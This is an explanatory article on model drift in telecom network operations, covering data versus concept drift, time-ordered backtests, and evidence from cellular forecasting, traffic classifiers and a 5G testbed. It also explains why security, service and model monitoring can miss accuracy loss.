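# Model drift in network operations: how deployed AI loses accuracy and how operators detect it

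## Models in network operations and what it means for them to drift

Model drift is a loss of accuracy in a machine-learning model already in use, either because the data have changed since training or because the same data now imply something else. It matters to telecom and internet operators because they use such models to forecast demand, find faults and adjust equipment on networks that change often, as subscribers move, phones get new software and engineers add capacity. *Model Drift in Dynamic Networks* (2023) describes the appeal of forecasting models: an operator can react before a fault or a surge in demand does harm. If the model has drifted, the operator reacts to a wrong forecast, and *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) says the loss of accuracy comes with "no intrinsic error signal".

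Engineers train a model by fitting it to past examples with recorded inputs and outcomes. They deploy it by connecting it to live data and sending its output to a person or machine that acts on it. Until someone retrains it, the model keeps applying the relation between inputs and outcomes that held during the training period. The true value (many papers say "label" or "ground truth") is the actual outcome, which can be used to score a prediction. The label delay is the time between a prediction and when its true value becomes available. It ranges from about a second to never, depending on the job, and limits how soon anyone can measure a loss of accuracy.

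A mobile network has two main parts. The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations that exchange radio signals with phones, together with the equipment that controls them. The core sets up connections and carries traffic to the internet. *Scalable Context-Aware Graph Attention for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Mobile Networks* (Malacarne, Hoel-Høiseth and colleagues, 2026) describes a national network with about 4,000 base stations, most of which cover three 120-degree sectors. All this equipment produces key performance indicators (KPIs), routinely collected statistics such as data volume, throughput or the share of calls that drop. The dataset in *LEAF* (Liu, Bronzino and colleagues, 2021), a study with co-authors at the US carrier Verizon, contained 224 KPIs per base station per day.

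### What the models do

In LEAF, the capacity forecasting model takes the KPIs of all the base stations up to a given day and predicts one KPI, such as the volume of data sent to phones, for each base station 180 days later. Planners use the forecast to decide on network extensions, and they need at least 180 days to make that decision, prepare the extension and carry it out. The network measures the KPI anyway, so obtaining the true value takes no extra effort, but it arrives half a year after the forecast, when the operator may already have paid for the extension.

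Anomaly detection uses the same kind of data on a shorter timescale. The system that Malacarne and colleagues built takes in recent KPI series, hourly from around 12,000 sectors in the RAN and every five minutes from gateways in the core. It reconstructs each series and forecasts its next steps. The gap between the computed and measured values gives each KPI an anomaly score, and a score above a threshold raises an alert. The operator runs the system live in the core, where staff use the alerts in daily monitoring. Checking the system's accuracy is difficult because nobody has a complete list of the faults. A traffic spike during a public event is statistically unusual but not a fault, while some real degradations are discovered only later, through trouble tickets or configuration changes. The researchers therefore had operations experts judge a selection of cases. The threshold is based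 on the size of errors in an earlier period, so it can become outdated along with the model.

A traffic classifier identifies the web service behind an encrypted connection, and an operator's equipment can then give some classes of traffic priority over others. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, uses the size, direction and timing of a connection's first 30 packets, plus some summary statistics, to pick one of 102 services. The dataset Abbasi used, *CESNET-TLS-Year22* (Hynek, Luxemburk and colleagues, 2024), was collected on an internet provider's network over a year and has labels for 180 services. The correct label comes with the traffic, in the server name, if the connection transmits that name in readable form. Encrypted Client Hello, an extension that hides the name, also removes the label. Abbasi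 chose the classifier's inputs for this situation, in which an operator most needs the classifier but may have the least means of checking it.

The same asymmetry is worse for quality of experience, the quality a user perceives. A video provider can read it from its own software, but the internet provider that carries the stream sees only encrypted packets and must infer the quality from them, as *Inferring Streaming Video Quality from Encrypted Traffic* (2019) explains. *Video QoE Metrics from Encrypted Traffic* (2025) uses WhatsApp video traffic to estimate a picture-quality score and a frame rate, which is off by 1.7 frames per second on average. Engineers use such estimates to monitor service and manage resources. The 2019 study assembled more than 13,000 sessions of known quality for training, but an operator normally never learns the true quality of an ordinary customer's stream.

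Throughput predictions are easier to check because a device can measure its own throughput. For *Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023), Palaios, Vielhaus and colleagues drove four vehicles more than 3,000 km through a test network near Nuremberg and predicted the highest data rate each could get. Their inputs came from the vehicles' devices, the base stations and the core network, and the phones on board logged the actual rate every second.

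Some models control radio resources automatically, with no person in the loop. *Operationalizing AI/ML in Future Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual technique, reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out settings and receives a reward when service improves, for instance through lower latency. One system in the review manages the channels of a wireless LAN, and its developers trained it in a simulated copy of the network for safety. In mobile networks, such programs can run in O-RAN, a radio access network (RAN) architecture with open interfaces between its parts. Its RAN intelligent controller (RIC) has two parts. The near-real-time RIC runs applications called xApps, which steer the radio network. The non-real-time RIC supervises them and passes updated models and policies down across an interface called A1, according to *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods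 in Future 6G Networks* (2026). The programs take in data on traffic, interference and user movement, and output a setting that the network applies. Feedback should come quickly, since throughput and latency respond to the new setting. But it covers only the chosen setting, so the effect of any other setting stays unknown, and each action also changes the data that come in next.

Not all of this is everyday practice. Liu, Zhang and colleagues cite a report that 88% of the telecom industry's proof-of-concept AI projects fail to reach live deployment. This is presumably one reason so much drift research uses recorded data.

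### Data drift and concept drift

Let x stand for a model's inputs and y for the quantity it predicts. The probability of meeting a given pair of the two splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x)

Data drift is a change in P(x), how often each input x occurs. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), how likely each outcome y is for a given input x.

In this invented example, a model uses the number of active users to estimate how often a cell (the area that one set of radio equipment serves) will be congested. During training, the load was light in 80% of hours and heavy in 20%. The cell was congested in 5% of the light hours and 50% of the heavy ones, or 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14% of all hours. Then a housing estate opens nearby and the load is heavy half the time, which raises congestion to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 50% = 27.5%. The increase in users is data drift, but here it doesn't make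 the model less accurate. The model's congestion rates for light and heavy hours are still right, so it also estimates 27.5% from the new loads.

Now the operator adds capacity. The users stay, so P(x) does not change, but only 10% of heavy-load hours are now congested. The actual congestion rate falls to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 10% = 7.5%. The model still applies the old 50% rate and forecasts 27.5%. This is concept drift, and planners who trusted the forecast would pay for an unnecessary extension.

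Data drift can also make a model's forecasts less accurate. Suppose the training data contained few hours of heavy load, and the model estimated their congestion rate at 60% instead of 50%. That error adds 2 percentage points to the overall forecast when a fifth of all hours have heavy load, and 5 points when half do, even though P(y | x) has not changed. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, report this argument from earlier work that accuracy on a type of case counts for more when that type becomes more frequent. Loads higher than any in the training data are even riskier because the model has to extrapolate.

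Whether the upgrade counts as concept drift at all depends on the list of inputs. Write c for the cell's capacity. A model without c can only capture an average over the capacities that were around during training:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c) · P(c | x), summed over all values of c

The upgrade changes P(c | x), and so the left-hand side changes. If c had been among the inputs, P(y | x, c) could have stayed the same, and the upgrade would have been data drift. Authors disagree about what to call the case where c is missing. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) lists changes in such a "hidden context" separately from concept drift, while *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) treats drift from unobserved causes as a form of concept drift, called latent. An operator knows the capacity and can add it to the inputs,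 but this helps only if the training data include cells at the higher capacity. That is more likely for one model across hundreds of base stations, as in LEAF, than for a model of one cell.

The wider vocabulary is inconsistent, so a reader has to check each paper's formula. Barboza and colleagues note that most definitions count any change in P(x, y) as concept drift. Webb and colleagues adopt that definition, so they would count the housing estate as concept drift too. They describe "prior probability shift" as a common name for a change in P(y | x), while Bayram and colleagues use it for a change in P(y), the overall frequency of outcomes. "Covariate shift" and "virtual drift" usually mean data drift that leaves P(y | x) unchanged. The LEAF paper defines concept drift in one place as a changed relation between inputs and target, and in another as any decline in a model's accuracy over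 time, which is model drift as defined above. Palaios and colleagues apply the term "concept drift" to radio conditions whose statistics change within a few metres of driving.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

A cell upgrade happens on one day, while other changes in a network take years or recur every weekend. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) gives an early version of the usual way to classify drift by its timing. In sudden drift, a new source of data replaces the old one at once. In gradual drift, both sources are active for a while, and the new one supplies more and more of the data. Incremental drift, which many authors treat as gradual drift, happens in steps so small that they are noticeable only over a long period. In recurring drift, an earlier state returns.

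LEAF finds all of these types of drift in a cellular network. Software upgrades cause sudden drift, as did the COVID-19 lockdown of spring 2020, which upset forecasts of data volume. The constant installation of new equipment causes gradual drift. Every KPI that LEAF forecasts also has a weekly cycle. The type of drift also depends on how much of the network a model covers. If an operator upgrades 500 cells over a year, each cell changes suddenly, but the data for a model shared by all of them changes gradually as the proportion of upgraded cells rises.

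Webb and colleagues object that such labels are too vague to apply consistently and propose quantitative measures instead. The magnitude of a drift is the distance between the distributions at its start and end, and its path length is the total movement in between. Both measures are needed because in a weekly cycle, for example, the magnitude from one Monday to the next may be close to zero even though the path length is large.

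Sources differ on whether a weekly cycle counts as drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) gives the difference between workdays and weekends in public transport as an example of recurring drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the term for changes that nobody could foresee, and treats hot summers and cold winters as part of the concept. For a deployed model, the answer depends on its inputs and the period its training data covers. The LEAF models receive the day of the week or work on time series, so they should be able to account for an ordinary Saturday. But one set of them was trained on 90 days of data ending on 1 July 2018, which included about a dozen weekends and no winter. For these models, the first December in use is as new as an upgrade. Studying seasonal change requires far longer records. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* (2026), a dataset from the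 Czech research network, sets a minimum of two full yearly cycles for studying drift from one year to the next, and three for testing a year-ahead forecast on a complete held-out year.

### Faults and attacks that resemble drift

Accuracy can also fall because the data feed has broken. In the LEAF data, some records of peak user numbers went missing between July 2019 and January 2020, and forecasts of that KPI were worse for much of the period. The missing records are not evidence that subscribers' habits had changed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues list dropped packets, biased sampling and changes in data format among the hazards of data collection, and these have similar effects. The remedy is to repair the feed, and retraining on the damaged data would probably reduce accuracy further. Malacarne and colleagues fill gaps with zeros but add a flag that marks the value as missing, so the model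 can distinguish a failed counter from an idle cell.

Changes to the measuring equipment are harder to classify. In the tenth week of 2022, an update to the flow exporter, the software that turns packets on the Czech network into records of connections, altered the packet sequences in those records. Abbasi left out weeks 1 to 10 for that reason. The model's inputs changed even if the traffic itself did not, so this is data drift by the definition above. Because the new version is permanent, there is nothing to repair, and the model needs training data from after the update. The same applies when an operator revises the definition of a KPI, which the LEAF researchers count among the causes of drift in their data.

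A software fault in the prediction pipeline is simpler to fix. If a new release sends data volumes in megabytes to a model trained on gigabytes, the forecasts become useless even though neither users nor cells have changed. Correcting the code makes the forecasts usable again. If the fault is in the network itself, such as a bad base station release that makes calls drop, an anomaly detector that raises an alert is working correctly. Retraining it to accept the new drop rate as normal would hide the fault.

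Bayram and colleagues list adversarial activity among the causes of concept drift, which is fair statistically. If someone shapes one kind of traffic to resemble another, P(y | x) changes for the classifier, as it does for the congestion model after an upgrade. Operators should still treat this as a security matter, because an attacker can adapt to the retrained model and try to plant misleading examples in the data for the next retraining.

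## How fast accuracy falls, and how to estimate it before deployment

Before deploying a model, an operator with a long enough record of past data can use a time-ordered backtest to estimate how quickly the model will lose accuracy. Engineers pick a date in the past and train the model only on data available by that date. They then score the model, without retraining it, on each later week or month in the record. A plot of the errors against the time since training shows how long the model would have stayed accurate enough to use.

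### Setting up the backtest

Write E(T, a) for the error of a model trained up to date T, in a test period that starts a days later. This error can grow with a because the model is out of date, but also because the later period is harder to forecast for any model. To separate the two causes, engineers can train a second model up to the start of the later period and score both models on it:

loss from ageing = E(T, a) − E(T + a, 0)

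Suppose a static model's error grows from 10% to 18% in a year, and a newly trained model has an error of 16% in the final month. Then ageing accounts for only 2 of the 8 points of increase. The other 6 would have appeared even with a newly trained model.

Backtests of forecasts with a long label delay need a gap between the last training inputs and the forecast date. On day T, a planner forecasting 180 days ahead knows outcomes only up to that day, so the newest complete training example pairs the inputs from day T − 180 with the outcome on day T. If the backtest trains on inputs up to day T, it has to pair the most recent ones with outcomes from the 180 days after T. The model then learns from outcomes that would not have been available in service, and the backtest will understate its error.

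A single training date is risky because one awkward month can pass for ageing. Abbasi repeated the whole classifier experiment from three training periods in 2022. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated 20,000 deployments with random training dates and random model ages, each with one year of training data. They divided the mean squared error at age dT by the error at training time t₀:

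E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

A ratio of 1 means no loss. The charts show the ratio's median and its 25th and 75th percentiles. For some models, the median error stayed reasonably low while the gap between the percentiles grew, so individual results became less reliable. An operator can check for this by plotting the spread across base stations as well as the mean.

The record must also be long enough to cover seasonal patterns. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* backtests 28-day forecasts of one university-like institution's traffic from a series of starting dates. It measures error using MASE, where 1 matches the error of a simple forecast that repeats past values. A model trained on 40 weeks scored 1.37, and one trained on two full years with a yearly cycle built in scored 0.87. Without the yearly cycle, two years of data gave 1.39, no better than 40 weeks. The yearly cycle began to help only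 when the training data covered a complete year. Adding another year for testing gives the two-year minimum stated earlier.

Measurement faults in the data can look like model ageing. In May and June 2024, a partial failure of the monitoring probes cut the traffic recorded on the Czech network to a median of about 43% of its usual level. The series has no gap there, so a backtest would score the model against incorrect traffic values. Someone has to mark such periods and exclude them from the backtest.

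### Why random splits hide drift

Many published tests shuffle all the records, train the model on most of them and test it on the rest. This is a reasonable check that the model has done more than memorise its training examples, but it gives very little information about how accuracy falls over time, because the model has trained on days before and after each test day.

The congested cell from the previous section shows how a random split can hide drift. The operator's upgrade cut the congestion rate in heavy-load hours from 50% to 10%. Suppose it happened halfway through a year of data, with the same load before and after. In a random split, half of the heavy-load hours in the training set come from before the upgrade and half from after, so a model without the date among its inputs learns a rate of about 30%. The test set has the same mixture, so the forecast looks right on average. Once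 deployed, the model would forecast 30% in a cell where the rate is now 10%. A time-ordered test would train the model on the first half of the year and reveal an error of 40 percentage points when it forecast 50% for the second half.

Flawed tests can also overstate the accuracy of traffic classifiers. *SoK* (2025), a review of encrypted-traffic classifiers, describes studies that split one connection into several samples and put some in the training set and some in the test set. A model can then score well by recognising the connection. The review also warns about inputs that change over time for reasons unrelated to the application, such as the timestamps that computers can add to TCP packets. These can reveal when the traffic was recorded, which helps a model in a shuffled test but not on the following month's traffic. *One task to rule them all* (2025) cites earlier work that found fundamental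 flaws in the methods of many well-known classifier studies, which can inflate the reported accuracy.

Random splits remain common. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) use them for the main tests of a new classifier in *When Handshakes Go Dark*, and acknowledge that such tests measure accuracy only while the data's distribution stays the same. Their separate tests in time order gave much lower scores.

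### Four years of forecasts from one cellular network

LEAF, which Liu and colleagues first published in 2021 and revised until 2023, is the main long record of a static model in a cellular network. The data are daily measurements from a large US city and its suburban and rural surroundings, from 1 January 2018 to 28 March 2022. The number of base stations grew to 898, of which 412 were present throughout. The roughly 1.08 million daily records contain 224 KPIs, and LEAF forecasts six of them 180 days ahead: download volume, peak number of active users, download throughput, the success rate of connection set-ups, the call drop rate, and the share of time lost to gaps in voice calls.

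They measured error by the NRMSE, the root mean squared error divided by the range of the KPI:

NRMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ) / (y_max − y_min)

Here yᵢ is a measured value and ŷᵢ its forecast. They treat values under 0.1 as very good.

The static model for download volume was trained on data ending on 1 July 2018, and its published error curve starts in mid-March 2019. The error jumped in April 2020 with the first COVID-19 lockdown, stayed high until about October, and then returned to normal without retraining. It rose slowly again from March 2021 to a peak around January 2022. With CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the NRMSE averaged 0.116 and was below 0.1 on 473 days, fewer than half of the days in the curve.

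The jump is weak evidence about the effect of a model's age. A forecast for 1 April 2020 used data from early October 2019, before any lockdown, so a model trained that same week would have failed too. The slow rise is more likely to reflect ageing, because by March 2021 the training data were more than two and a half years old. But the network had also grown. The curve covers every base station in service on each day, including stations that did not exist in 2018, and some of the rise may come from those.

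Changing the model made little difference. For download volume, decision-tree methods, a nearest-neighbour method and a neural network for time series all followed the same pattern. So did CatBoost models trained on between one week and one year of data. One week gave slightly larger errors, while two weeks did about as well as a year and took an eighteenth of the training time. This is unsurprising, because data from before 2018 cannot show what subscribers will do in 2022. The year-long window is puzzling, however, since the data as described begin only six months before the training date.

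Errors for the other KPIs changed over time in different ways. Those for voice gaps rose in short, sudden bursts. Errors for four of the six KPIs had a weekly pattern, which is a reason to score a backtest in whole weeks. The exceptions were call drop rate and voice gaps, whose errors had no obvious weekly pattern. The NRMSE can also make a KPI look easier to predict than it is. Liu and colleagues call voice gaps the hardest of the six to predict, yet one of their models averaged 0.055 on them, half the figure for volume. The standard deviation of voice gaps is 8.5 times their mean, so a few extreme values probably widen the range in the denominator and make ordinary errors look small. The NRMSE works well for tracking one KPI over time, but comparing KPIs with it needs more care.

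The more recent *CESNET-TimeSeries26* also compares an ageing model with a newly trained one. Researchers trained a seasonal model on one year of traffic from the Czech research network and left it unchanged for the next 20 months. They measured error by SMAPE, which divides the absolute error by the average of the forecast and the true value, so it can't exceed 200%. The median SMAPE rose from 25.5% to 123.9%. If every forecast were off by the same factor, that would mean forecasts going from about 1.3 times too high or too low to more than 4 times. A model of the same type, retrained every 30 days on the latest year of data, stayed near 29.5%, so nearly all of the increase came from the static model's ageing. The static model's error exceeded 1.5 times that of a freshly trained model after about 2.3 months.

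The speed is less certain. The paper gives it as 11.3 points per quarter, but a rise of 98.4 points over 20 months averages almost 15 points per quarter. The lower figure may be the slope of a fitted line. The test also used only 40 series, from 20 institutions and 20 individual IP addresses, all with few gaps. In the full dataset, 2.8% of IP addresses have series that complete.

### Sudden loss after an upgrade

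Both of those records describe decline over months, but a change to the network can do similar damage in minutes. In *RANPILOT*, a paper for the SIGCOMM networking conference, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this on a 5G testbed with O-RAN equipment. They added a cell, a routine way to improve coverage, and kept two models they had trained on the old layout. One predicted throughput so that a video service could adjust to it, and the other raised an alarm whenever the network departed from the normal behaviour it had learnt.

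To see how far the traffic had changed, they cut a 20-minute recording into 2-second pieces and compared each piece x with every piece z in the training data:

similarity of x = max over z of (x · z) / (|x| |z|)

The similarity score is 1 if some training example has the same proportions between its measurements as the new piece. About 8% of the traffic after the upgrade scored below 0.7. In a 20-minute recording split into 600 pieces, that is 48 pieces, or 96 seconds. The rest still resembled the training data, so overall similarity hardly changed. But in the low-scoring pieces, the throughput prediction was off by more than 10 Mbps, and video stalled often, especially for moving users. Most failures coincided with updates to the radio control policies, such as handovers to or from the new cell.

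The anomaly detector did worse, raising many false alarms because the new cell caused harmless interference with its neighbours that the old layout had never produced. In the later experiments, the outdated detector's accuracy was between 30% and 50%. Conventional retraining took 20 to 31 minutes to restore the two models' accuracy, and Yu and colleagues propose preparing them in advance on emulated data instead. All these results come from one testbed, and the 8% comes from a single 20-minute recording made after the upgrade, so that figure is an example and shouldn't be used for planning elsewhere.

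An ordinary backtest can miss a sudden loss of accuracy after a cell is upgraded. The test data may contain no upgrades, or it may contain several hundred on different dates, in which case averaging the error across the network dilutes the effect of each one. An operator that logs its changes can regroup the same test results by the number of days before or after each cell's upgrade. Losses that were scattered across the year will then appear together at day zero, the day of the upgrade.

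Engineers can estimate the effect of a change that has never happened on the network by altering the test data. Guan and colleagues randomly deleted packets from the test traffic without retraining their classifier. Accuracy fell by at most 2.2 percentage points when they deleted 5% of packets, and by up to 9.6 points at 20%. Duplicating packets, as retransmission does, lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Changing the encryption algorithm had a much larger effect. The classifier identified 98.6% of connections correctly when the test traffic used the same algorithm as the training traffic, but between 64% and 77% when it used others. Website owners can make that change without telling the internet provider. These tests measure how sensitive a classifier is to a given change, but the operator still has to judge how likely the change is.

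### Traffic classifiers over weeks and months

Several teams have followed encrypted-traffic classifiers through the year of Czech traffic in CESNET-TLS-Year22. They usually report the macro-F1. For each service, F1 combines precision P (how much of the traffic labelled as that service really belongs to it) and recall R (how much of the service's traffic the classifier finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

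The macro-F1 is the plain average over all services, so a rarely used service counts as much as a popular one.

Abbasi trained a compact classifier on four weeks of traffic from spring 2022. Its macro-F1 was 0.90 after 3.5 weeks, 0.85 after 11.5, 0.75 after 19.5 and 0.69 after 35. Nearly half of the loss occurred in the eight weeks from about late June to late August, when Czech universities are on holiday. The holiday may have changed the mix of traffic, but the score did not recover in the autumn. The test includes only the 102 services the classifier had learnt, so the decline must come from changes in their traffic rather than from new services. A model with 112 times as many parameters started from a higher score but also lost about 20 points over the year.

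Guan and colleagues found a similar loss on an easier task with ten services. Their classifier, trained in the second week of 2022, fell from a macro-F1 of 95.4% to 87.4% after 16 weeks, 79.9% after 33 and 75.2% after 47. The flow exporter was updated in week 10, between training and the first of these tests, so part of the fall may reflect a change in measurement. But Abbasi, who did not use data from those weeks, saw about the same loss in less time, so the update probably does not explain the whole fall.

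In *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a single week of data from the start of 2022. The static version averaged an F1 of 0.55 over the year, against 0.86 for a version retrained whenever a drift detector raised an alarm. Most of the static model's loss in accuracy came at once, in March. Soukup and colleagues attribute it to changes in the monitoring infrastructure, which left the model with inputs in a form it had never seen. The 0.55 is therefore largely the effect of a software update rather than of changing traffic.

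Their analysis of individual inputs is more useful for judging how a classifier will lose accuracy over time. After March, the drift returned every few months, mainly in the sizes of the first and fourth packets of a connection and the direction of the fourth. Websites send their security certificates in those early packets, and a replacement certificate can have a different length. The drift was also very uneven across services. Dozens never triggered the detector, although the paper's counts are inconsistent (it says that 83 of 159 services drifted at least once, but elsewhere that 54 never did). Average accuracy across all services can therefore fall because the classifier no longer recognises a minority of them.

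Results vary even more over weeks. Guan and colleagues ran the same ten-service test on two kinds of traffic. With TLS, the older way of securing web connections, the score was slightly higher after three weeks than at the start. With QUIC, the newer protocol, it fell from 85.3% to 75.1% over the same period. The QUIC recordings all come from one month in late 2022, so the drop may reflect an unusual month rather than the protocol itself. *FlowXpert* (2025) describes a malicious-traffic detector trained on one day, 1 March 2021, from the MAWI archive, which holds short daily recordings. A week later, the detector found only 43.65% of the malicious traffic, though it still recognised 96.21% of the harmless traffic. A second version, trained on a day in June 2023, found 69.30% of the malicious traffic after a week. One day is very little training data, and attackers have no reason to keep their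 traffic the same from week to week.

*One task to rule them all* describes a consensus that changing traffic makes classifiers obsolete and that they need frequent retraining. There is good evidence that classifiers become obsolete, but in these tests the retraining interval could be anything from days to several months. Only a backtest on the operator's own traffic can narrow that range.

### The 91% figure, and models that barely age

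Vela and colleagues tested four standard model types on 32 datasets and saw degradation over time in 91% of the 128 combinations, or about 116 of them. This is the source of the popular claim that 91% of machine-learning models degrade over time, but the study did not survey models that companies had deployed. Its data came from 15 airports, 11 company shares, four hospital departments and the weather in Basel, and none came from a communications network. The study also used only datasets without abrupt changes in the predicted quantity and models that were accurate at the start, so models in a network with regular upgrades could well do worse. The 91% figure also doesn't measure how much accuracy the models lost or how soon they lost it.

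Among the remaining combinations, some models of patient traffic and weather kept almost the same error for several years, even though the data had strong seasons or a downward trend. One neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model trained and tested on the same data stayed accurate.

Daily retraining brought essentially no benefit to a model that predicted network performance for Puffer, a research service that streams video to the public. In an eight-month trial, Puffer delivered 14.2 years' worth of video to 56,000 users and randomly assigned each session to one of several programs for choosing the video quality. One of these programs relied on the model, which was trained on Puffer's own data. Network performance varied so much between sessions that small gains from retraining would have been hard to detect, but a decline like that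 of the traffic classifiers should have been visible. The source of the training data seems to have mattered more than its age. Sophisticated programs that had done well in simulators struggled to beat a simple rule in live use, while the program whose model was trained on live data beat it.

The difference is probably due in part to how far ahead each model predicts. Puffer's predictor forecasts seconds ahead and can use the connection's recent behaviour. When a network slows, the inputs change along with the outcome, so the model can follow this data drift. LEAF's models rely on a relation between their inputs and an outcome 180 days later, and those inputs include nothing that happens in between.

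How fast accuracy falls also depends on who controls the relation that the model has learnt. A connection that was slow a moment ago is likely to be slow now, and this holds from year to year. The link between a web service and the size of its fourth packet lasts only until the service's engineers change something. A short horizon alone does not guarantee that a model stays accurate. The throughput model on the 5G testbed also worked from recent traffic, but it failed when a new cell introduced handovers that it had not been trained on.

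Whether the type of model matters depends on what has changed. In LEAF, all the models for download volume got worse together because demand had changed, and a different algorithm would not have helped. Vela and colleagues excluded abrupt changes like this and found differences between algorithms. An operator can check which case applies by backtesting two or three different types of model with the same training date. If their errors rise in the same month, the network or its users have probably changed. If only one model's error rises, the problem is more likely that model, and a simpler one may stay accurate for longer.

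## Why the loss raises no alarm

A backtest may show an operator that a model will probably need retraining after three months, but once the model is in service, no alarm goes off when it loses accuracy. Security staff watch for attacks and network staff watch for outages, and a drifted model looks normal to both.

### What security and service monitoring check

Security monitoring looks for signs of an intruder, such as a login from an unexpected account, a program file changed without a recorded update, an application reading data it has no permission to read, or traffic that matches a known attack. The US standards institute NIST is adapting these checks to AI. The detection section of NIST's draft profile aims to find and analyse possible attacks and compromises, according to a law firm's summary, Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial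 Intelligence* (2025). For models from outside suppliers, NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) recommends continuous monitoring for adversarial behaviour, leaked data and compromised components.

Drift leaves none of these traces. In the earlier example, a congestion model kept forecasting that 27.5% of hours would be congested after an upgrade had cut the actual figure to 7.5%. The model's file is still identical to the one the engineers installed. It runs under the same account, reads the same KPIs and sends its output to the same place. A file-integrity check would correctly report no change, because only the network has changed. The check is more likely to raise an alarm when engineers retrain the model to correct the drift, because retraining alters the file.

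Service monitoring checks whether a system is running, responds in time and returns output in the right format. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) calls this operational monitoring and distinguishes it from functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. The congestion model passes the operational check because a wrong forecast takes no longer to compute than a right one, and 27.5% is a valid percentage. Many models cannot return output that looks invalid. A decision tree can only return values derived from its training data, so its output stays within the old range however the network changes. A plain classifier trained on 102 services assigns one of them even to a connection that belongs to none.

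| Type of monitoring | What it checks | Result for the drifted congestion model |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Logins, permissions, file changes, known attack patterns | Normal |
| Service | Running time, response time, format and range of the output | Normal |
| Model | Forecasts against true values, or changes in inputs and outputs | 20 percentage points too high, once the true values are in |

Even model monitoring can miss this case if it has no true values. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, that true values are often unavailable while a model runs, so engineers track changes in its inputs and predictions instead. But the upgrade left the congestion model's only input unchanged, so its forecasts do not change either. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral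 graph analysis* that drift in attack detection can also invalidate a model's decisions without changing the distribution of the data.

### Late true values

Label delay alone can hide a loss of accuracy for months. LEAF forecasts 180 days ahead for 898 base stations. At one forecast per station per day, an operator would issue 180 × 898 = 161,640 forecasts of a single KPI before it could score the first. Drift detectors that monitor a model's errors are little help in the meantime because they need a continuous supply of true values, as *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) points out.

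The delay hides some changes better than others. If a large upgrade takes place on day 0, then on day 1 the operator can score the forecast that the model made on day −179. That forecast assumed the old capacity, so the measured error rises at once. The operator learns little from this about the model's current forecasts, but has a reason to investigate.

Suppose a model forecasts 180 days ahead, and on day 0 engineers change the definition of one of its input KPIs but not the quantity it forecasts. The forecasts that fall due over the next 180 days were made from inputs under the old definition, so they continue to score well and the error chart stays flat until day 180. By then, planners may have acted on half a year of bad forecasts made under the new definition.

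### Averages and spare capacity

When the true values do arrive, operators often summarise the errors in one figure for the whole network. If a share p of equally weighted cells sees its error multiplied by k, the mean error rises by:

relative rise = p × (k − 1)

Suppose 100 cells have the same error, and then the error doubles in five of them. The mean error rises by 5%, which could easily be less than an ordinary change from one week to the next. To raise the mean by 20%, those five cells would need five times their usual error. The root mean squared error rises slightly more, by about 7% when the five cells double their error, because it squares the errors before averaging them. Weighting cells by traffic makes errors in quiet areas even harder to detect. If the five cells carry 1% of the traffic, doubling their error raises the weighted mean by only 1%.

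Averages of signed errors can hide even more. If the forecasts for five cells are 20 Mbps too high and those for another five are 20 Mbps too low, the errors cancel and the mean does not change. An average over time can also hide short failures, such as those on Yu and colleagues' 5G testbed. Counting the cells whose error has doubled would reveal a local failure that the mean hides.

A cell that does get a wrong forecast may still serve its users well. Suppose it can carry 100 Mbps, and the model forecasts a peak demand of 60 Mbps when the actual peak is 80. The forecast is a quarter too low, but no user notices because the cell has capacity to spare. Users are affected only by the shortfall:

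shortfall = max(0, demand − capacity)

Two years later, the peak reaches 110 Mbps. The model's forecast is again a quarter too low, at 82.5 Mbps, so the planners add no capacity and the cell is 10 Mbps short. The relative error is the same as before, but the cell no longer has spare capacity to absorb it.

Networks have a lot of redundancy by design. In *A Framework for a Network Anomaly Detection Architecture*, Graf, Du and colleagues (2026) observe that this redundancy keeps most network changes from harming end-to-end connectivity. They are writing about network changes in general, but redundancy also protects users from a model's bad decisions.

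An over-forecast may never harm service. In the congestion example, the unnecessary extension would cost money, but it would also reduce the cell's congestion further, so the service charts would show an improvement. The extra capacity would then help hide the model's next mistake.

### Actions that remove the evidence

A forecast often leads to an action that changes the outcome. Suppose a model flags 20 cells as likely to be congested next week, and engineers move users from all 20 to neighbouring cells. None of the 20 becomes congested. If the model was right about 18 of them, the engineers prevented 18 problems. If it was right about only two, 18 of the moves were unnecessary. The records look the same either way, because they show only what happened after the users were moved. The operator can still count the congested cells that the model failed to flag. But to estimate how many moves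 are unnecessary, it would have to leave some flagged cells alone, chosen at random from those where congestion would do little harm.

An automatic controller can make its own forecasts come true. If it switches off one of a cell's frequency bands whenever it forecasts little traffic, the recorded traffic on that band is zero, which matches the forecast even on an evening when users would have filled the band. Some of their traffic will move to the cell's other bands, but a chart of the switched-off band will not show it.

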